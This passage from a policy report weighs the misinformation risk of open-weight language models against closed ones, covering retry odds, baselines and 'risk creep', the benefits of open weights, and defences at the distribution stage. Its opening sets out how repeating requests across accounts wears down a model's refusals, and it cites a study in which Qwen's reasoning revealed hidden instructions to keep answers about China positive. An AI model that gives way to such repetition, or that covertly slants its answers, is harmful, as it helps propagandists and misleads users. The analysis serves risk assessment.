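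After 20 attempts, the uncensored model's advantage over Claude shrinks from 14 times to about 1.4 times. But a host can interrupt the attempts by banning the user's account, which nobody can do to the owner of a private copy. If the host bans an account after five requests, the user's chance of success with Claude is 26%, and the user needs four accounts to get back to the 69% chance of 20 uninterrupted attempts.

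Repeating requests until the model complies is also less practical for someone who wants a lot of text. At about 17 requests per article, getting a thousand false articles from Claude would involve more than 16,000 refusals, which the host could notice.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The scores apply to the requests that real users make, not only to prompts designed to defeat safeguards.
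- Each attempt has the same independent chance. In practice a model may refuse the same request every time, while a user may get better at asking.
- Every success is equally useful. A small uncensored model may write a worse article than a large closed one.
- The uncensored model stands for open weights in general, though the other open models complied less often.

The results also measure compliance, not harm. A fourteenfold difference in compliance does not mean 14 times as many misled readers, because people might never read most of the articles.

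### Small additions over many releases

The calculation of misuse risk used closed models as the baseline, but an uncensored model is already available for download. Compared with that model, the next open model that complies with 80% of requests for misinformation adds no further risk of misuse.

A developer can compare a new model with a world that has only older technology, such as that of 2023, or with one that includes the riskiest models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) finds that developers are inconsistent about stating which baseline they use. It warns that under the second, every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

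As a hypothetical example, developers might accept a new open model if it made misinformation at most 5% more harmful than the previous model did. If every release reached that limit, the harm after 20 releases would be about 2.7 times the original level (1.05²⁰). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline instead of the previous model would reveal this increase.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, explicitly or implicitly compare their models' risks with those of rivals' models. Such comparisons could let risk rise gradually from one release to the next, which the paper calls the "boiling frog" effect. They could also cause a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's framework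 tries to prevent that by requiring its safeguards to remain stronger than the rival's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments against fixed historical standards from marginal assessments, and Williams and colleagues report that it has warned of "risk creep".

They also list conditions under which one more risky model would not increase misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the existing risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The influence operations that stayed with ChatGPT or Claude despite free alternatives suggest that switching is not always easy.

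The risks added by different developers cannot always be summed. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the risk of human extinction, argues that ten developers who each raise the risk by 1% a month together raise it by 10%. A commenter replied that the third developer of a deadly technology adds much less risk than the first, because the first may be enough to cause the disaster. The original poster partly agreed, but noted that simple addition works better when each risk is small.

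Both arguments apply to misinformation, one to deliberate propaganda and the other to accidental errors. A propagandist who already has a suitable model gains little from a similar one. But accidental errors increase with the number of people who use a model. If two clinics each install an open model that gives bad medical advice, more patients are harmed than if only one did.

Compliance has little room to grow, since a model that already complies with 80% of requests can increase its compliance by at most a quarter. Future increases in risk are more likely to come from models that write more convincingly, work in more languages or run a whole campaign. A developer that tested only whether its model refused would miss these changes.

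### What people gain from open weights

Outside research is the best-documented benefit of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that relied on open models, including work on text watermarks, preventing models from revealing sensitive information, and how filtering training data affects toxicity. Most of the tampering experiments also needed the weights. Closed services can make research on harmful content impossible because their filters suppress the material researchers want to study.

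Seger and colleagues reply that developers could give researchers and auditors special access without publishing the weights. This would support much of the same research, but the developer would decide who got access and could withdraw it later.

Special access is a poorer substitute for open weights when hospitals want to keep patients' records on their own computers, as many of those that adopted DeepSeek do.

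Kapoor and colleagues cite Typhoon, a group of Thai language models, as an example of adapting open models to other languages. Such adaptation could reduce misinformation if the adapted model makes fewer mistakes, but it could also help a propagandist sound like a local.

People who download a model avoid the cost of training it. At February 2024 prices, computing for the Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million, and Bengio and colleagues say that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The wider economic benefits are less certain. According to the 2024 paper that proposed the marginal-risk test, they are largely undocumented, and open models are unlikely to reduce the concentration of power among chip and cloud companies.

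Openness spreads the power to decide what a model may say. A closed model's developer sets those limits for everyone, whereas someone with an open model's weights can change them. Few users do, and the rest may adopt the developer's political preferences along with its model. CEPA, a Washington research organisation, describes a study in which Qwen's reasoning revealed instructions to keep answers about China "positive and constructive". Such controls can carry over into applications that other companies build on Chinese models. A closed model may have similar biases, but outsiders cannot retrain it as freely.

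People can also use open models to find false content. A social network or fact-checking group could adapt one to its own language and run it over millions of posts without paying another company for each check. The benefit depends on accuracy, and open models did substantially worse than closed ones in a test of recognising false climate claims.

The evidence for many of these benefits is as incomplete as the evidence for harm. Researchers can point to particular studies, hospitals and languages, but they have not measured the total benefit in a way that would let anyone weigh it against the harm.

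### Acting on models or on distribution

If distribution is often the harder part of spreading misinformation, companies that control it may be able to do more than the model's developer. Each point of action reaches different people:

| Where to act | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Everyone who uses the model unaltered | Altered copies and models already released |
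| The model's host | Requests on its own service, including repeated attempts | Private copies elsewhere |
| Social networks | Groups of fake accounts, whether people or any model write the posts | Private chatbots and outside websites |
| Advertising companies | Sellers who pay to promote a fake cure or product | Unpaid posts |
| Web hosts | Fake newspapers and harmful chatbots on their servers | Sites that move to a less careful host |

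Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend that defenders look for coordination between accounts instead of judging posts one at a time. Defenders then don't have to decide whether a machine wrote a post or whether its claim is true. This approach suits operations like the network of accounts posing as Americans on X, which mostly posted opinions. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also suggest stricter identity checks in high-risk settings and limits on mass engagement, which would make it harder for each fake account to gain influence.

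These measures have drawbacks. Genuine campaigners may also post similar messages at the same time, and identity checks could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia add that aggressive removal can strengthen conspiracy theories and that publishing too much about detection helps operators avoid it.

Social networks also have to use their power, and X apparently left the accounts in that network open. Narayanan and Kapoor asked social networks to study and report how much machine-written misinformation they carry, and companies that host models to publish audits of misuse. Those figures would help with the second and fourth steps of the marginal-risk test, which assess how much harm already exists and how much open models add.

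Advertising companies could be especially useful against people who sell false cures, because a seller has to pay for the advertisement and give customers a way to buy. The company can check the seller's identity and the medical claim, whichever model wrote the text. It can do nothing about a false answer from a clinic's private chatbot, because the answer never passes through an advertisement or a social network. Patients depend on the clinic to choose an accurate model and to replace it when someone finds a mistake.
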